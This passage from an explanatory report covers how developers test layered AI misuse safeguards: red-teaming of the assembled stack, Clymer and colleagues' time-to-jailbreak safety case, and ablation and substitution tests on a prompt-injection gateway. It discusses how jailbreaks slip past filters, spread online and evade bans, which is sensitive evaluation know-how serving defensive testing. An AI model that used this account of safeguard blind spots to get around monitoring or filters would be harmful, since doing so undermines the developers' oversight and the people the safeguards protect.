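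The counts come from simulated faults in one simulated stack, so they won't carry over to a commercial product. But they are good evidence that component tests and end-to-end tests find different faults, and that a developer who has the resources for both should run both.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute recommends a process for evaluating safeguards against misuse that leaves room for both kinds of test:

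1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes the requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop people who have access from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
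3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient. The institute accepts red-teaming of the combined safeguards or of single components, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. It wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or at least assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks after the launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements, and show the reasoning to outsiders.

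The institute wrote the process for many different products and threats, so it makes sense to accept either kind of red-teaming. But the developer then has to work out which evidence supports which claim. Good results from testing five components separately don't establish that users can't get help with a cyberattack. If the safeguards plan lists five working layers, the developer needs more than a clean end-to-end test to show that each one works. Writing down the requirement first makes a mismatch between evidence and claim easier to spot.

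The process doesn't cover security measures against model theft, so a developer could follow all five steps and still not know what would happen if someone stole the weights.

### A safety case built from separate tests

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues' example is a detailed plan for combining separate tests into one estimate of risk. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, evaluating all the safeguards at once is often difficult, which is a practical reason to test them separately.

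The plan measures safeguards by how long it takes to get past them, which avoids a problem with attack success rates. Wang and colleagues point out that a red team that finds one brilliant jailbreak and stops will report a 100% success rate. If the team also tries 99 jailbreaks that don't work, the rate will be 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable.

In the main evaluation, experts write a set of requests that covers the route to harm. Hired red-teamers and participants in a public bounty programme try to get these requests answered, in any order and any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the helpful-only model would give). Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered in a given time.

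In this evaluation, Clymer and colleagues replace account bans with a time penalty. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to open new accounts, and experts then adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a novice with the helpful-only model asks five questions a day and needs 200 answers, which takes 40 days. Anyone who gets all 200 answers has a 10% chance of causing the harm. In the main evaluation, red-teamers spend 30 extra days looking for ways past the safeguards, and the developer would have banned each of them 15 times. The second team finds that replacing an account takes two days. The safeguards therefore add $30 + 15 \times 2 = 60$ days, so attackers need 100 days instead of 40.

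In general, if $r$ is the number of answers, $Q$ is the number a novice would ask for per day, and $E(r)$ is the extra time that the safeguards cost, then

$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An attacker who perseveres has the same chance of success as before, so the benefit comes from the people who give up in the meantime. Suppose that 50 out of 100 attackers are willing to spend 40 days and only 20 are willing to spend 100. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from five to two. If one of the 100 would have succeeded without any AI, the AI system's own contribution falls from four to one. (The example assumes that nobody succeeds earlier or improves their chances by carrying on. The full model adds up the chances for every possible amount of time.)

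### What the safety case has to assume

The calculation needs six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some of them are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values:

- nobody succeeds in less than two weeks;
- a fixed number of attempts happen each year, spread evenly over time;
- the attempts are independent of each other;
- the AI system affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes;
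- attackers ask for the same things in the same order as they would without safeguards;
- attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

The developer also has to show that the red team is at least as capable as real novices and has no reason to hold back. Red-teamers who own shares in the company, for example, might prefer not to delay a launch.

I would worry most about the independence of the attempts.

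Suppose that nine of ten red-teamers need the 60 extra days, but one finds a wording that gets past the filters and needs only ten extra days. The average falls only from 60 days to 55. But if that person posts the wording online, every attacker needs at most 50 days in total. If the people who give up between day 40 and day 100 do so at a steady rate, 45 of the 100 attackers will keep trying for 50 days. The AI system then contributes about 3.5 successes instead of one, and the safeguards lose most of their benefit.

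In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the red team keeps working after launch, searching the internet for jailbreaks and buying them on black markets if needed. The developer promises to fix or restrict the system within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. In one simulation where the safeguards suddenly stopped working, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a month would have been soon enough. That margin depends on the example's parameters, and a real developer would have to estimate its own.

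The safeguards also depend on each other. In this hypothetical stack, the developer bans accounts that send suspicious-looking requests, and updates the model and the filters every day with newly discovered jailbreaks, some found by the output filter and others through public reports and bounties. If the filters don't recognise a wording, the attacker gets an answer and keeps the account, and the developer doesn't learn about the jailbreak unless someone reports it.

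The calculation can handle this if the developer adds the ban penalty separately for each red-teamer, as Clymer and colleagues propose. The person with the unrecognised wording then gets a short search time and almost no penalty. Combining one group's average search time with another group's average number of bans would be a mistake, because the most dangerous attackers are likely to have both short search times and few bans.

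Switching off bans may also change how red-teamers search. A red-teamer whose account stays open can try hundreds of small variations. A real attacker might instead practise on another product that runs the same model, then use only the wording that works. The time penalty gives red-teamers some reason to be careful, but a developer could check the total by actually banning a few of them. Clymer and colleagues warn that the results would be noisy, but a large error should still show up.

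The daily updates also need adjusting, because a red-teamer with a jailbreak that works on everything could get the whole set of requests answered in an afternoon. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day and might lose the jailbreak overnight. In the example, the developer therefore runs the update after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can test the updates separately by giving variations of one known jailbreak to several people and measuring how long each variation remains useful.

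Finally, the case assumes that the safeguards stay switched on. It relies on the developer's commitment to keep them and on the fact that no outsider seems both willing and able to remove them. This evidence doesn't rule out mistakes by the developer's own staff, such as an engineer forgetting to switch a filter back on. Regular checks on each layer, like the proof tests in an industrial plant, would make the case stronger.

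Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It suits slow projects that need many answers, and they say it is hard to apply where a few requests could cause serious harm. Still, using it requires a developer to write down how the separate results fit together, so other people can challenge the assumptions.

### Switching off a layer

An ablation test removes one layer and measures how much worse the stack performs. Testing seven layers this way takes seven extra runs, while testing every combination takes 128 in total. If the attacker adapts to the defence, each run also needs a new search for attacks. The main weakness of ablation is that two layers can block the same attacks. Removing either one alone then changes nothing, so both look useless, even though removing both would severely weaken the stack.

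It also matters what "off" means. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied BARBICAN, a gateway that their own research group built to catch malicious instructions hidden in text that AI agents exchange with outside tools. Its last classifier checks only borderline inputs, and the gateway blocks whatever remains in doubt. They sent it 25,000 prompts and switched that classifier off in three ways:

- When the gateway provisionally allowed the borderline inputs, 674 decisions changed.
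- When it treated them as unresolved, 135 changed.
- When it used its normal fallback for a missing classifier, which is to treat them as malicious, 12 changed.

A developer could honestly report any of these numbers as the classifier's contribution, and the largest is 56 times the smallest.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend adding a substitution test, which keeps the layer in place but makes it always return the same verdict. Making the classifier always answer "malicious" improved 12 decisions, while making it always answer "harmless" worsened 140. The classifier could therefore affect only 152 decisions, and all 152 inputs were attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position could do no better than one that called everything malicious.

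They confirmed this by installing a much stronger classifier. It correctly recognised 202 harmless borderline inputs, but the gateway blocked them anyway, and only 16 decisions changed overall. When they put the same classifier in an earlier layer, 1,015 decisions changed, and the gateway caught more attacks with fewer false alarms. Testing the classifier alone would have shown that it was better, but not that its position in the gateway limited its effect.

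A substitution test, which replaces a layer's verdicts with constant ones, takes only two extra runs. Yet none of the 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed came with measurements from constant verdicts, while 16 came with measurements from removing or isolating parts. The test shows whether a layer's verdicts matter for the inputs used, which may not include the attacks the layer is meant to stop. It also doesn't apply directly to a layer that rewrites prompts instead of giving a verdict.

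### Other ways to expose hidden failures

An ablation test that removes the strongest layer shows how well the remaining layers would work if attackers learned to beat it. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with their guard classifier. The test requires a full new round of attacks on a deliberately weakened copy of the product. It can also be misleading, because the strongest layer against one attacker may not be the strongest against another, as happened with their guard. The remaining layers also receive many easy cases that the guard would have blocked, so a good result doesn't show that they would stop the few attacks that get past it.

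A developer can test the layers without removing any by recording every layer's verdict on each request, even after one layer has blocked it. The records immediately show whether a filter never blocks anything and which layers miss the same requests. This takes more computing time because every request goes through the whole stack. The model also has to answer requests that the stack would normally have stopped, so the developer must store the answers safely. If the model refuses, the developer still needs an answer from the helpful-only model to test the output filter.

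The log should include what the system did with each verdict. BARBICAN's stronger classifier gave 202 correct verdicts that made no difference, but it would have looked very useful in a log of verdicts alone. Prompts written to beat one layer are also a poor guide to what people would write to beat all of them.

A no-safeguard control sends the same attacks to the model without the filters, to show whether the attacks that a filter blocked would have worked without it. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest two quick checks before a larger experiment, one with attacks and one with harmless prompts. If the unprotected model refuses nearly all the prompts in both checks, testers won't learn much about the safeguards from the experiment. The control takes little work for a fixed set of prompts, but more when an attacker has to search for new ones. Testers also need to say whether the model still had its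 refusal training.

Shah and colleagues suggest loosening the safeguards' thresholds to make the system easier to attack, or telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work. Either advantage helps compensate for the possibility that real attackers will put in far more effort than the red team. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who build the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

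Suppose a filter blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and none of 300 attacks gets through. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.8, 12 get through, and the developer can study them and see whether the later layers stop them. All 12 scored between 0.5 and 0.8, so slightly better wording might get them past the normal filter too. Changing a threshold takes almost no work, but someone could release the loosened version by accident.

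However, the developer can't work out from the 12 failures how often attackers would succeed at the normal threshold. An attack that scores 0.1 gets through at both settings, so the red team still has to find it in the usual way. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that methods for turning stress-test results into a number sufficient for deciding whether to launch are underdeveloped.

One useful way to choose among tests is to start from the safety case and attack its assumptions. If the case relies on a classifier detecting questions about one step in making a biological weapon, testers should look for questions about that step that the classifier misses. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the obvious targets would be the cost of replacing an account and the assumption that attackers don't share jailbreaks.

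### Matching the test to the decision

A developer with little time should start with a quick component test of every layer, because these tests can be automated and will find a filter that is switched off. Skilled red-teamers are scarce, and their time is usually best spent on the assembled stack, where they can find attacks that exploit several layers together. Ablation and substitution tests are most useful when the developer is deciding whether to keep, move or replace a layer.

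The table applies this to five common decisions. "Published" means the named source recommends the main test, and "inferred" means the recommendation follows from experimental results or from the arguments above.

| Decision | Main test | What to add | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model's weights | Capabilities of the helpful-only model | Attempts to remove the refusals by retraining | Published: Shah and colleagues; Wang and colleagues on retraining |
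| Launching a product | Red-teaming of the assembled stack, for each major configuration | A component test of every layer | Published: Wang and colleagues; GovAI on configurations |
| Replacing a filter | Old and new filters on the same requests, including those that the other layers miss | A substitution test, then an end-to-end test that counts false refusals | Inferred, except the substitution test: Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş |
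| Adding a layer | Attacks on the stack with and without the new layer, adapted to each version | False refusals with and without it | Inferred from the results of Alotaibi and Ahmed |
| Estimating residual risk | Time needed to get past the safeguards, combined with the cost of bans and a model of how many attackers give up | A small trial with real bans | Published: Clymer and colleagues; the trial is inferred |
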